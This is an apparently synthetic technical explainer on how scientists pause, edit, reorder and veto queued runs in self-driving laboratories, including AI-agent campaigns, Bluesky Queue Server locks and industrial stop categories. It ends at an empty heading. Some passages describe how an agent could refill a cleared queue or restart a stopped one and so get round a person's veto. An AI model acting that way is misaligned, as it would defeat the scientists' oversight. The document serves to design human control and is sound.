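# Pausing, editing and vetoing queued experiments during a running autonomous campaign

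## What can a scientist still change after approving a campaign?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments as well as running them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the work as a repeating cycle: predict, select an experiment, carry it out, measure, learn from the result and select again. King traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery. Eve followed Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes.

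A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal, in which earlier results help to choose later ones. Each experiment or measurement in it is a run. Scientists often approve the campaign rather than each run. They set the goal, the permitted conditions and the number of runs, and the software does the rest. They can still halt the equipment, change the list of waiting runs, or veto a run so that it does not take place. How much these interventions can change depends on what the equipment is doing when the command arrives.

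### Once round the loop

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at the University of Toronto to find which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a small aromatic compound, into an organic dye. Chemists prepared 28 tiny reactions by hand in the wells of a plastic plate, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The measuring was automated. An LC-MS instrument, which separates a liquid into its components and identifies them by mass, took a small injection from one well at a time. Each injection was a run. An agent, here a language model that operates laboratory software through tools, selected the next well.

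Before the campaign could start, the agent drafted the campaign's limits, which covered the wells, the objective, the measuring method and the maximum number of injections. The software showed these limits to the researcher on an approval card, which the researcher approved once. A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act at all. When the agent tried to submit an injection with the switch off, the software blocked it.

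From then on, the agent read the results so far and proposed a well. The software checked that the well was on the approved list and not already waiting, that injections remained, and that the method was the approved one. The run then joined the queue, the ordered list of runs accepted for execution but not yet started. In Toronto, the scheduler (the program that holds the queue, assigns equipment and starts runs) took runs in order of arrival and had room for 20. The instrument then performed the injection. A run that has started but not finished is "in flight". When the data file came back, a background program woke the agent, which interpreted the signals, recorded a result and proposed another well.

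Many laboratories run the same kind of loop with an optimiser in place of the agent. An optimiser is an algorithm that proposes the next runs from the results so far. It often uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results and picks the run that looks most worthwhile.

The agent can continue the campaign for hours without a message from the researcher. In the longest such stretch, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

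### Approving, watching, leaving

A scientist can approve every run before it starts, which gives the most control but makes the laboratory wait for each approval. At the other extreme, the scientist approves the campaign and leaves it unattended until it finishes or breaks down. On-the-loop oversight falls between the two, with runs proceeding without individual approval while a person watches and may intervene.

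Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, argue for the middle course from experience. Their laboratory at Boston University tests the mechanics of 3D-printed structures, and one of its campaigns ran more than 25,000 experiments over two years. They changed many settings along the way based on what they saw, without pausing the experiments. They write that in most campaigns published up to then, people had no meaningful input after the set-up, apart from restocking materials. They find that reasonable for campaigns of a few days, but less and less realistic as campaigns stretch to weeks and months.

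On-the-loop oversight and no oversight can look identical in the software's records. The Toronto log shows when the researcher wrote, but not whether anyone was watching the screen during those eight and a half hours.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation in a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale its most familiar form. In that version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the computer gives the person a restricted time to veto an action before carrying it out automatically. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. In the 1978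 version of level 6, the computer tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.

Requiring approval for every run is level 5. On-the-loop oversight is meant to be level 6, but whether it is depends on the queue. People have a level 6 veto if a run waits for an hour where they can see it. If the scheduler starts the run as soon as the optimiser proposes it, they learn of it only once it is under way, which is level 7, even though nobody changed a setting or gave up a right. One campaign can move between the two levels several times in a day.

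Laboratory researchers also have their own scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) list its five levels, from assisted operation to full autonomy, and place Adam and a handful of later platforms at the fourth. The older scale is more useful for determining who can still stop a run, because this one ranks how much a laboratory does unaided.

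### The interventions, on a queue of four runs

Suppose a scheduler has accepted four runs on one reactor. Each lasts 30 minutes and mixes the same two solutions, but runs 1 to 4 are set to 40, 60, 80 and 100 °C respectively. Run 1 started ten minutes ago and is still running. Runs 2, 3 and 4 are waiting.

| Intervention | Run 1, in flight | Runs 2, 3 and 4, queued |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run in flight | Holds, at once or at the next safe point | Wait behind it |
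| Stop the queue after the run in flight | Finishes normally | Keep their places; none starts until somebody restarts the queue |
| Reorder | No effect | Run 4 moves ahead of Run 2, for example |
| Edit parameters | Too late | Run 3 goes ahead at 70 °C instead of 80 °C |
| Strike out a run | Too late | Run 3 disappears; Run 4 follows Run 2 |
| Change the campaign's limits | Usually no effect | May stay as they are, while the optimiser proposes nothing new above 70 °C |
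| End the campaign | Finishes or aborts, depending on the system | Do not start, and no new proposals follow |

Most of these commands are older than self-driving laboratories. *A scripted control system for autonomous hardware timed experiments* (2013) describes physics software whose queue the user can reorder, pause or set to repeat. In *Binospec Software System* (2019), an observer at a telescope can delete marked rows from the list of exposures, or pause the list once any image is complete. People now share some queues with AI agents. At a synchrotron, a large shared X-ray source, the queue in *Self-driving Multimodal Studies at User Facilities* (2023) was open to both, so software may be altering the list while a person reorders it. The same family of software can accept other requests during a run (*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, 2026),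 so a veto does not have to wait for the instrument.

Unlike the other commands, changing the limits controls which experiments the optimiser can propose. Striking out Run 3 removes one experiment at 80 °C, but the optimiser may well propose another at that temperature. Lowering the maximum temperature below 80 °C prevents this, but does not necessarily affect a run that the scheduler has already accepted.

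About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation of their design. It is a fairly serious one, because a limit that somebody can change outside the approval step protects less than the card suggests. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

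A limit can also change how an agent searches. When Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with the same agent and a simulated instrument, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st. They ran only one replay at that setting, so the evidence is weak, but a scientist who raises a limit may change the order of the experiments as well as their number.

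The Toronto researcher could also stop the agent in two ways. The Stop button cancelled the agent's current action, while the emergency stop blocked all further submissions and kept the agent from waking until someone released the emergency stop. Neither button interrupted an injection already running on the instrument, and their descriptions don't mention removing runs already in the queue. Nobody pressed either button during the campaign, so they remain untested in practice.

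These commands cannot fix every problem. For their study, Wu and colleagues staged a transfer that halted halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Pausing the queue keeps such a fault from affecting the next run, but someone still has to pick up the vial, by hand or, as in their experiments, with a remotely controlled robot arm.

### Why this is harder than managing computer jobs

A scientist can't always pause or redo a queued experiment the way an operator can with a job on a shared computer, though the two queues look alike. The operator can often suspend a job, let another go first and resume the original where it left off. If a job goes wrong, the operator can delete the output and run it again on the same input.

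A chemical run uses up its inputs, so if Run 1 was a mistake, the solutions it consumed are gone and there may not be enough left for Run 4. The remaining solutions also keep changing while they sit in their bottles. If a scientist pauses the queue for two hours after Run 1, Run 2 may give a lower yield because the solution has aged, not because of the temperature. The optimiser receives only temperatures and yields, so it cannot distinguish the two causes.

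*Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheduler for a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that makes and tests dye-like molecules. Several sets of experiments share the platform's robots, but the team did not let the scheduler suspend a partly completed task to run another. Some steps had to follow a fixed or minimum wait. Others had to follow before too much solvent evaporated, and since the platform had no sensors to judge how long that would take, the scheduler allowed no gap. It treated each chain of such steps as one block, and before starting a block it simulated the movement of plates to check that none would get stuck. On equipment like this, a person cannot simply insert an urgent run between two others. In retrospect, Canty and colleagues wanted a way to monitor idle samples so that the system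 could add steps to preserve them, which chemists call parking.

Results are even harder to take back. The statistical model that Snapp and Brown describe predicts the outcome of an untried experiment as a weighted average of a starting assumption and all earlier results, with nearby results usually counting most. Suppose a clogged tube had given a falsely high yield at 60 °C the day before. Runs 2 and 3 may be in the queue only because of that result. Deleting the result corrects the model's next proposal, but the two runs stay in the queue unless somebody removes them too. Any runs that the false result prompted overnight have already used their reagents.

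By this measure, a mistake in the Toronto campaign could do little harm. The reactions had finished before the agent began, and each injection drew only 0.2 microlitres, so a pointless run used instrument time and very little else. Liu and colleagues describe the harder case, in which an agent's decisions start new reactions, as future work.

### Intervention delay and the veto window

The intervention delay is the time from the start of a problem until a command takes physical effect. It has three parts:

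intervention delay = noticing + deciding + execution

Noticing lasts until a person or monitor detects that something is wrong. Deciding means diagnosing the problem and choosing a response. Execution is the time between the command and its effect on the equipment. It can be long even when the button responds instantly. For example, a command to stop after the current run takes effect only when that run ends.

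Each run has its own veto window, which is the time between the run becoming visible to a person and its start. If the queue runs in order, the window equals the time left in the current run plus the length of all the runs queued ahead of it. Suppose the four example runs appear on the screen now, with 20 minutes left in Run 1. Run 2 then has a window of 20 minutes, Run 3 has 50 minutes and Run 4 has 80 minutes.

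A veto works only if it is entered before the run starts. Suppose Run 3 will start 50 minutes after it enters the queue, but should not take place because its temperature, 80 °C, is above the solvent's boiling point. If a scientist notices the problem after 35 minutes, thinks for ten and takes two to log in and remove the run, the veto is entered at 47 minutes, three minutes before the start. If the scientist notices after 40 minutes, the veto comes at 52 minutes, when Run 3 has already been heating for two, and the scientist can only pause or abort it. Reordering the queue can also make a veto late by accident. If a colleague had moved Run 3 to the front, the scientist would have had 20 minutes instead of 50.

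Many problems begin outside the queue. A needle that clogs during Run 1, which has no veto window, spoils that run and every later one that starts before somebody acts.

How long a scientist has to intervene depends more on the design of the loop than on any rule about who may veto. The agent in Toronto had instructions to submit one well per turn. If the instrument was idle, that well would start almost at once, leaving a watching scientist seconds to stop it. The same queue could hold 20 runs. If each took 15 minutes, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, a run added at the back of a full queue would have waited close to five hours.

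## What happens to the equipment when someone pauses or stops a run?

Some commands take longer to execute than others, and execution is the last part of the intervention delay. The choice of command also affects the state of the sample and the data afterwards. Manufacturers use "pause", "stop" and "abort" for different things, so the button labels don't reliably indicate what a command will do.

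### Pausing a scan in Bluesky

Bluesky is a Python library that runs experiments at synchrotrons. The NSLS-II synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory publishes the library's documentation. A scientist writes a procedure, called a plan, as a series of small instructions such as "move this motor" or "read this detector", and a program called the RunEngine carries them out in order. Plans can contain checkpoints, which mark where the engine can safely resume.

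One of NSLS-II's examples is a scan with ten points. In each step, the motor moves to the next position and the detector takes a reading, with a checkpoint before each step. Pressing Ctrl+C once requests a deferred pause. If the scientist does this just after the third reading, the motor still moves to position 4 and the detector takes its reading before the engine pauses at the next checkpoint. The extra step takes about a second in this example, but the scientist could wait ten minutes if each step lasted that long.

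Pressing Ctrl+C twice within ten seconds requests an immediate pause. The engine processes no new instructions, stops every motor it has moved and runs any cleanup that a device's driver defines for a pause. The scientist can then enter commands to take readings or even move motors, but cannot start another plan until this one has resumed or ended.

When the scientist resumes the run, the engine rewinds to the last checkpoint and repeats the instructions it has carried out since that point. If the pause came while the motor was travelling to position 4, the engine sends it there again and takes the reading from the start. A deferred pause avoids this repetition because it takes effect at a checkpoint. Bluesky does not allow a checkpoint in the middle of a data point, so a rewind cannot combine parts of two readings.

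Rewinding works better for measurements than for chemistry. Repeating "move to position 4" leaves the motor in the right place, but repeating "add 2 millilitres" puts 4 millilitres in the flask. A checkpoint straight after each addition helps, but if the run pauses halfway through an addition, the scientist still has to guess how much went in.

"Paused" also refers only to the software. In NSLS-II's source code, the engine sends a stop command to each device that the plan has moved or set. If a device has no stop command, or the command fails, the engine logs this and carries on. If the plan has set a heater's temperature, for example, the heater's driver determines whether "stop" switches it off or leaves it at 80 °C.

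### Samples that cannot wait

A rewind works only if the sample doesn't change during the pause. Suppose a scientist is measuring a frozen film as it melts, taking one reading every ten seconds. If somebody pauses the scan for five minutes and then resumes it, the engine can return the motor to the right position, but the film will already be liquid. The readings would look like one continuous series even though five minutes of melting are missing.

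For samples that melt or age, a plan can include an instruction called *clear_checkpoint*, which leaves the engine with no checkpoint to return to. If somebody then asks for a pause, the engine aborts the plan instead, so the scientist loses the rest of the run but doesn't get misleading data.

This seems the right default, but it can surprise the operator, who may have asked for a pause because it sounded harmless. The plan's author made the choice in advance, perhaps months earlier. An on-screen warning that "pausing will end this run" would help. The source code also suggests that a deferred pause behaves differently here. The engine only records the request and acts on it at the next checkpoint, so a plan with no checkpoints left would probably run to the end.

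Unlike Canty and colleagues' scheduler, which never interrupted time-critical steps, Bluesky lets a person interrupt them, at the cost of the run.

### Stop, abort and halt

From a pause, a scientist can resume the plan or end it with *stop*, *abort* or *halt*. Both *stop* and *abort* let the plan run its clean-up steps, such as moving motors back to their starting positions. *Halt* skips those steps. NSLS-II labels it an emergency stop, but according to the source code, the engine still tries to stop the devices it has moved, release the equipment and close the data record.

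Clean-up can involve much more than moving a few motors. *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) describes an experiment that shuts itself down if one routine keeps failing. The control system closes the laser shutters, stops a laser, turns off the oven that supplies calcium and the machine that supplies molecules, removes the voltages from the ion trap and ends any remaining routines. If a halt skipped a sequence like this, somebody would have to carry out the steps by hand.

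In Bluesky, stop and abort differ only in the status saved in the data record. Stop records "success", while abort records "abort", as does halt. Either way, Bluesky keeps the data collected up to that point.

A run marked "success" can therefore be a ten-point scan that somebody stopped after four points because the detector was malfunctioning. A program that later gathers all the successful runs will include it. Unlike abort, stop doesn't accept a written reason, so the scan is saved without an explanation. Stop is still useful for plans that repeat until a person has seen enough, because stopping is the normal way to finish them.

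A run that somebody paused and resumed is even harder to recognise. Bluesky can record the time of each pause and resumption with the data, but NSLS-II describes this feature as experimental and leaves it off by default. Without it, a two-hour pause appears only as a gap between the timestamps of two readings. Someone reusing old Bluesky data should look for such gaps and compare the number of points in each run with the number requested, rather than rely on the status. Someone ending a run because of a fault should use abort and give the reason.

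*La Agente Óptima* (2026) takes a stricter approach in a service that connects a remote AI agent to a flow-chemistry robot. If a campaign ends for any reason, including an orderly stop or a crash, the service marks every unfinished run as failed and attaches a message explaining what happened. Where relevant, the message adds that the run was not carried over into the restarted campaign and that someone must submit it again. This discards some partial results that a chemist might have wanted, but it prevents anyone from mistaking them for complete ones.

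### Pauses on other laboratory equipment

OpenLab is Agilent's software for chromatographs, instruments that separate mixtures. According to Agilent's *Pause a sequence*, OpenLab can pause the queue after the current injection or after the current sample, which may consist of several repeat injections. If each injection takes 15 minutes, a sample has three, and someone pauses five minutes into the first, the queue will pause 10 minutes later under the injection option and 40 minutes later under the sample option. Both options stop the queue but let the current injection finish. Interrupting an injection requires the Stop button, which OpenLab disables while the queue is paused.

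VWorks, also from Agilent, coordinates robots and other devices that process plates of samples. Agilent's *Pausing the run* describes a button that pauses every run. The operator can then continue, abort the current task, or finish the plates already in the system without admitting new ones. If the operator moves a plate during the pause, they must correct the software's list of where everything is, or the robot may reach for a plate that is no longer there.

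Some VWorks systems have an interlock, a safety circuit that trips when a door opens. According to Agilent, the operator has to wait until every device has finished its current task before going in. If a door is still open when the operator resumes, the interlock trips and may make the run unrecoverable, even if the problem that prompted the pause was minor.

Agilent's *Emergency stops and pauses* distinguishes the software pause on the Bravo, a liquid-handling robot, from the red emergency button. The pause lets the current task finish, while the button stops the robot's head immediately. In most cases the Bravo can then resume from where it stopped.

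The red button on the Flex, a liquid handler from Opentrons, cancels the protocol as quickly as possible and prevents most movement. Opentrons tells users to keep it for collisions and imminent injury, damage or contamination, and to use the software pause for everything else, because they can resume after a pause.

Hamilton lets other programs pause, resume or abort a run on its Prep liquid handler over a network. An agent or an automatic monitor could therefore give the same commands as a person, but it could not press the red button.

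### The industrial definitions

Factory standards treat power and procedure separately when a machine stops, whereas laboratory software tends to mix the two. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power, while ISA-88, a standard for making products in batches, describes what happens to the procedure.

IEC 60204-1 has three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for robot arms:

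- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

A category 0 stop is uncontrolled. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it is still. Staying on the path matters if the arm is carrying an open vial between glass columns. A category 1 stop adds a short delay, which is about one second in *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, from a manual for an ABB robot controller. Other machines keep moving for a while without power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of reach until the machine has coasted to rest.

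According to a JVL motor manual's account of the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function. Bluesky's halt is not an emergency stop by that definition, because it is only a software command. The "emergency stop" in the Toronto campaign was not one either, because it left the instrument running.

ISA-88 describes a procedure as moving between states such as running, held, stopped and aborted. pupenasan, who publishes a framework for programming industrial controllers, says *pause* is for short interruptions, such as a brief shortage of material, and *hold* is for long ones. In Sepasoft's *Command and State Life Cycle*, a procedure can return to running only from "paused" or "held". A stopped or aborted procedure must be reset and started again. Rockwell Automation's batch software has *Stop a batch* for ending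 a batch when there is no emergency and *Abort a batch* generally for emergencies.

In practice, a pause waits for a suitable point. Rockwell Automation's *Phase Paused (PPD)* shows how programmers insert breakpoints where a procedure may pause, much like checkpoints in Bluesky. The controller continues to execute its logic at a breakpoint, so the programmer has to make sure that the procedure stays at its current step until somebody resumes it.

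Equipment passes through a "holding" state between "running" and "held", in which it can carry out steps of its own. A good hold can therefore be a small procedure that turns off the feed pump and keeps the stirrer going. The OPC Foundation applies this idea to laboratory devices. In its *7.1.6.1 Overview*, a held device must stop processing but may maintain the conditions that preserve its samples or cultures. In its *7.1.5.1 Overview*, an abort brings the device to a rapid safe stop, and someone must correct the fault and clear it before the device can be used again.

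The table below matches the laboratory commands to these definitions. The matches are approximate, and any match to category 2 holds only if the motors keep their power, which depends on their controllers.

| Laboratory command | Effect on the run | Closest ISA-88 command | Closest stop category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky deferred pause | Waits for a checkpoint; can resume | Pause | 2 |
| Bluesky immediate pause | Stops mid-step; can resume by repeating the step | Hold | 2 |
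| Bluesky stop or abort | Cleans up and ends | Stop | 2 |
| Bluesky halt | Ends without the plan's clean-up | Abort | 2 |
| OpenLab pause | Finishes; the next one waits | Pause, between runs | None |
| VWorks pause | Finishes current tasks; can resume | Pause | 2 |
| Bravo emergency stop | Stops mid-task; can usually resume | Hold | 0 or 1 |
| Flex emergency stop | Ends | Abort | 0 or 1 |

The most misleading term is "abort". In Bluesky it means an orderly end with clean-up, which a process engineer would call a "stop". Bluesky's "halt" is what the engineer would call an "abort". The terms vary even within industry. ISA's *Batch Control* (1995), the first edition of ISA-88, offers its states only as examples, and pupenasan finds the standard's use of "stop" ambiguous and reserves the command for abnormal endings. A laboratory that connects machines from several manufacturers should check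 what each command does on each machine.

### When stopping does the damage

A stop command acts on motors, pumps and heaters. It doesn't act on a reaction. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses a standard equation from control theory that makes the difference clear:

rate of change = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state of the system, including its temperature. f(x) is how the system changes when left alone, such as by reacting and losing heat to the room. g(x)u is the effect of the controls, u, such as cooling and adding reagents. Switching everything off sets u to zero, but the system keeps changing according to f(x).

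Run 2 in the queue of four mixes two solutions at 60 °C. Suppose the reaction gives off 200 watts and a cooling jacket removes 200 watts, so the temperature is steady. The vessel holds 1 kilogram of liquid, which needs 2,000 joules to warm by 1 °C. If the cooling stops, the liquid warms by 200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1 °C per second, or 6 °C per minute. If the solvent boils at 78 °C, it will boil in three minutes. It may boil sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

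Stopping the feed pump limits the danger to the unreacted material already in the vessel. If that material can still release 40,000 joules, it can warm the liquid by 20 °C, which is enough to boil it. If the stirrer stops, the two solutions may separate or mix poorly, and they can then react all at once when somebody restarts it.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a controller that changes each command from the AI as little as possible while keeping the system within safe limits. The closer the system is to a limit, the more slowly the controller lets it approach. Suppose the limit for Run 2 is 75 °C and the controller allows the temperature to rise each minute by at most a fifth of the remaining distance. At 60 °C the distance is 15 °C, so the allowance is 3 °C per minute. With the cooling off, the temperature would rise by 6 °C per minute, so the controller would keep the cooling on and removing at least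 100 watts. At 70 °C the allowance would be 1 °C per minute and the cooling would have to remove about 167 watts. If someone sent a command to switch everything off, the controller would leave the cooling on for as long as the reaction needed it. This would work only if somebody had described the reaction well enough in advance, which is hardest for a novel reaction.

Timed steps also continue during a pause. Suppose an enzyme should act on a plate of samples for 30 minutes before a robot adds acid to stop it. If someone pauses the robot with five minutes to go and resumes 25 minutes later, the enzyme will have acted for 50 minutes. The measurements will be wrong, but nothing will have raised an error. A pause in VWorks also stops the orbital shaker, and continuing the run does not restart it. Agilent tells the operator to restart it in a separate window before continuing. If the operator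 forgets, the plate will stand still for the rest of its incubation.

Stopping a liquid handler can also ruin a plate by leaving it partly filled. An eight-channel pipette fills a 96-well plate in 12 columns of eight. If it stops during the seventh column, 48 wells are full, eight contain an uncertain amount and 40 are empty. According to Hamilton's *My Run Stopped Early (power outage, collision, abort) on My Microlab Prep*, the operator should eject the tips as soon as possible after an abort, and any liquid in them also goes to waste. That liquid could be the last of a rare sample.

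Newer software offers ways to save the liquid. Since version 8.0.0 of its robot software, the Flex has paused after an error instead of cancelling the run. According to Opentrons, its recovery mode lets the user keep the liquid in the pipette even if the run can't continue. Formulatrix's *Error Recovery* describes a liquid handler that pauses after a pipetting error and displays the actual and expected volumes in the tip, so the user can judge what reached the plate. These features respond to errors the machine detects, so a person who stops a run for another reason may not get the same help.

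Equipment can also stay dangerous to people after it has stopped. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a heat sealer, whose heater plates stay hot for a long time. The paper recommends that the software check the actual temperature and enforce a cooling period before a robot or a person takes over.

### One leaking pump, eight commands

Suppose the pump in Run 2 adds the second solution to the first over 20 minutes, and the mixture then reacts for another 10 minutes. The plan has checkpoints at the start and end of the addition. Twelve minutes into the run, with 60% of the second solution in the vessel, a scientist sees liquid dripping from the pump. The table shows what each command would do, assuming stopping the temperature controller also switches off the cooling.

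| Command | Pump | Heat in the vessel | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the queue after this run | Leaks for 8 more minutes | Controlled | Finishes at minute 30 |
| Deferred pause | Leaks for 8 more minutes | Controlled until the pause, then as for an immediate pause | Can resume after the addition |
| Immediate pause of every device | Stops at once | No cooling or stirring | Resumes by repeating the whole addition |
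| Hold with cooling and stirring on | Stops at once | Controlled | Can resume with the remaining 40% |
| Stop with clean-up | Stops at once | Cooled to room temperature | Over |
| Halt | Stops at once | No cooling or stirring | Over, with a warm mixture in the vessel |
| Emergency stop, category 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | No cooling if it shares the power supply | Probably over |
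| Emergency stop, category 0 | Loses power at once | No cooling if it shares the power supply | Probably over |

The immediate pause leaves the vessel as hot as a halt does, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Resuming is worse, because the engine would rewind to the start of the addition and pump in the full amount on top of the 60% already there. If the plan's author had cleared the checkpoints, the pause request would instead have ended the run with a clean-up, which would have been much better.

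The hold is best for the chemistry. The pump makes what amounts to a category 2 stop while the jacket and stirrer keep working, so the scientist can tighten the fitting and resume the run. But the first 60% of the solution will have reacted for longer than planned, so the yield may not be comparable with those of the other runs. If comparing yields matters more than saving materials, the scientist should stop the run and repeat it.

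If the leak threatens somebody, the emergency stop is still the right button to press. Whether it also stops the cooling depends on how the laboratory was wired. According to JVL, the rule for emergency stops covers power to actuators that can cause a hazard. The feed pump and the robot arm can do so, but the cooling pump prevents a hazard. If the risk assessment permits, the laboratory can put the cooling on a separate supply so that an emergency stop doesn't leave a hot reaction uncooled.

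## How does scheduling software let people reorder, edit or remove queued runs?

Removing a run before it starts is simpler than stopping it halfway, because there is no hot vessel to cool and no half-filled plate to throw away. How well removal works depends on the scheduling software and on who else is changing the queue at the same time.

### Bluesky's Queue Server

Bluesky's RunEngine carries out one plan at a time. The Queue Server, added later, keeps a list of waiting plans and passes them to the RunEngine in order. *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II* (Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) describes it. One program, the manager, holds the queue and answers requests, while a separate worker runs the plans. People, scripts and AI agents can all ask the manager to add, move, update or remove waiting plans at any time. The plan already running is not part of the queue,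 so these changes don't affect it.

An update changes a run's settings but keeps its identifier, a code that stays with the run wherever it moves. The update fails if the run has already started. An update also replaces the submitter's name with the editor's. If a scientist lowers the temperature of an agent's run from 80 to 70 °C, the queue will list the run as the scientist's. According to Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API*, the name is not saved in the measurement data either. A laboratory therefore needs its own log if it wants to know later who proposed a run.

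People can also change several runs in one request. Gavrilov and colleagues call these batch edits "atomic", meaning no other request can interrupt them and they change the queue only if every item succeeds. If one of ten new runs has an invalid setting, the server rejects all ten.

Removals are less strict by default. If a scientist asks the server to remove Runs 2, 3 and 4 just after Run 2 has started, the server removes Runs 3 and 4 and leaves Run 2 running. An optional setting makes the whole request fail instead, but the default seems better for a veto because a failed request would leave Runs 3 and 4 in the queue. The scientist should still check the server's reply, which lists the runs it removed, to see that Run 2 is not among them.

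A request to stop the queue takes effect when the current run ends, and a colleague or an agent can cancel the request before then. A person can also add a stop to the queue as a separate item. For example, a stop between Runs 2 and 3 lets the scientist look at the result of Run 2 before deciding whether to restart the queue.

Bluesky's *Using the Queue Server* says that when a run fails, or someone aborts or halts it, the run returns to the front of the queue and the queue normally stops. If anyone then restarts the queue, the same run starts again. The manuals disagree about runs that someone ends with *stop*. *Using the Queue Server* says that these runs count as complete and are removed from the queue, but Bluesky's *Controlling Run Engine Manager* says that they stay first in the queue. Anyone who ends a run early should check the front of the queue before restarting it.

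Many people will use buttons rather than typed commands. Control System Studio's *Queue Server* describes a screen with buttons that move a run up, down, to the top or to the bottom, delete or duplicate it, or clear the whole queue. It also describes a read-only screen for wall displays. By default this screen shows the server's text messages and hides the queue, so a person watching it may not see that a bad run is queued until they open the queue panel.

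### Editing a queue while it moves

The Queue Server numbers waiting runs from zero, starting at the front. While Run 1 is running, Run 2 is at position 0, Run 3 at position 1 and Run 4 at position 2. Suppose a scientist tries to remove Run 3 by typing a command to remove position 1. If Run 1 finishes before the command arrives, Run 2 starts, Run 3 moves to position 0 and Run 4 moves to position 1. The server then removes Run 4 and reports success, and Run 3 starts after Run 2.

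Bluesky's manuals therefore advise people to count from the back while the queue is running. Run 3 is second from the back, or position −2, and stays there when Run 2 leaves the front. Counting from the back fails if somebody adds a run there, as agents usually do, but the run's identifier works in both cases.

| What happens before the command arrives | Remove position 1 | Remove position −2 | Remove by identifier |
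|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes Run 3 | Removes Run 3 | Removes Run 3 |
| Run 2 starts | Removes Run 4 | Removes Run 3 | Removes Run 3 |
| An agent adds Run 5 at the back | Removes Run 3 | Removes Run 4 | Removes Run 3 |
| Run 2 starts and an agent adds Run 5 | Removes Run 4 | Removes Run 4 | Removes Run 3 |
| Runs 2 and 3 have both started | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. In the last row, the scientist acted too late, but the failure is at least visible. The wrong removals are worse because they look like successes, and because the laboratory loses a run it wanted and carries out the one it meant to remove.

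The server gives the queue a new version code whenever the queue changes, so a program can tell when its copy is out of date. However, the editing commands have no option to make a change only if the queue is still at the version the program last read. A program that removes runs for people should use identifiers throughout and show the person which run it actually removed.

The worker may reject a pause request that arrives while the RunEngine is between two plans. Bluesky's documentation describes this as unlikely, and the remedy is to send the request again. A person who leaves right after requesting a pause could miss the rejection.

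### Clearing the queue while an agent refills it

In autostart mode, the Queue Server starts the queue whenever it contains a run and the equipment is ready. This mode suits an agent that adds runs at irregular times, but it can undo a person's attempt to clear the queue.

Suppose autostart is on and Run 1 will finish at 10:20. At 10:05 a scientist sees that the agent is proposing runs above the solvent's boiling point and clears the queue, removing Runs 2, 3 and 4. The agent receives no notice of this, and at 10:10 it adds another run at 80 °C, which starts at 10:20. If the agent had added the run at 11:00 instead, it would have started immediately.

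Switching autostart off solves only part of this, because clearing a queue doesn't stop it. Anything the agent adds before Run 1 ends will still run. The queue stops by itself only if it is empty at 10:20.

Stopping the queue works better. Once Run 1 has finished, the queue stops and autostart switches off. The agent can still add runs, but they wait until somebody restarts the queue. But an agent with access to the start command can restart the queue itself.

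A lock closes this gap. Whoever locks the server chooses a key, and the server then rejects certain commands from anyone who doesn't supply it. A queue lock covers changes to the list of runs, while an environment lock covers the commands that start, pause or stop work. The table shows what each action does in the example above if the agent sends only commands that add runs.

| Scientist's action | Runs 2, 3 and 4 | Runs the agent adds afterwards |
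|---|---|---|
| Clear the queue | Removed | Start after Run 1 |
| Stop the queue | Wait | Wait |
| Lock the environment | Start as usual | Start as usual |
| Lock the queue | Start as usual | Refused |
| Lock the queue, then clear it with the key | Removed | Refused |
| Lock the queue, then stop it | Wait | Refused |

Both locks block commands but do not stop the server's own work. If a scientist locks a running queue and leaves, the server will still carry out every run in it.

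This could be dangerous in one of the situations for which Bluesky recommends a lock. A scientist locks the environment before entering the hutch, the shielded room that holds the sample, so that no remote user or agent can start a plan. They can still add runs to the queue, however, and if autostart is on, the server may start one while the scientist is inside. The manuals don't discuss this combination, but it follows from their descriptions of locking and autostart. The safe course is to switch autostart off first. Sending a stop request doesn't work if the queue is idle, because the server accepts one only while the queue is running.

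Locking the environment also prevents colleagues without the key from pausing a run or stopping the queue through the server. Restarting the manager doesn't remove the lock. A laboratory can set up an emergency key in advance, but that key only unlocks the server, so a colleague has to use it before sending the stop. The lock can have a name and a note, which the server shows in its error messages. It would be sensible to put a telephone number in the note.

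### Who may change the queue

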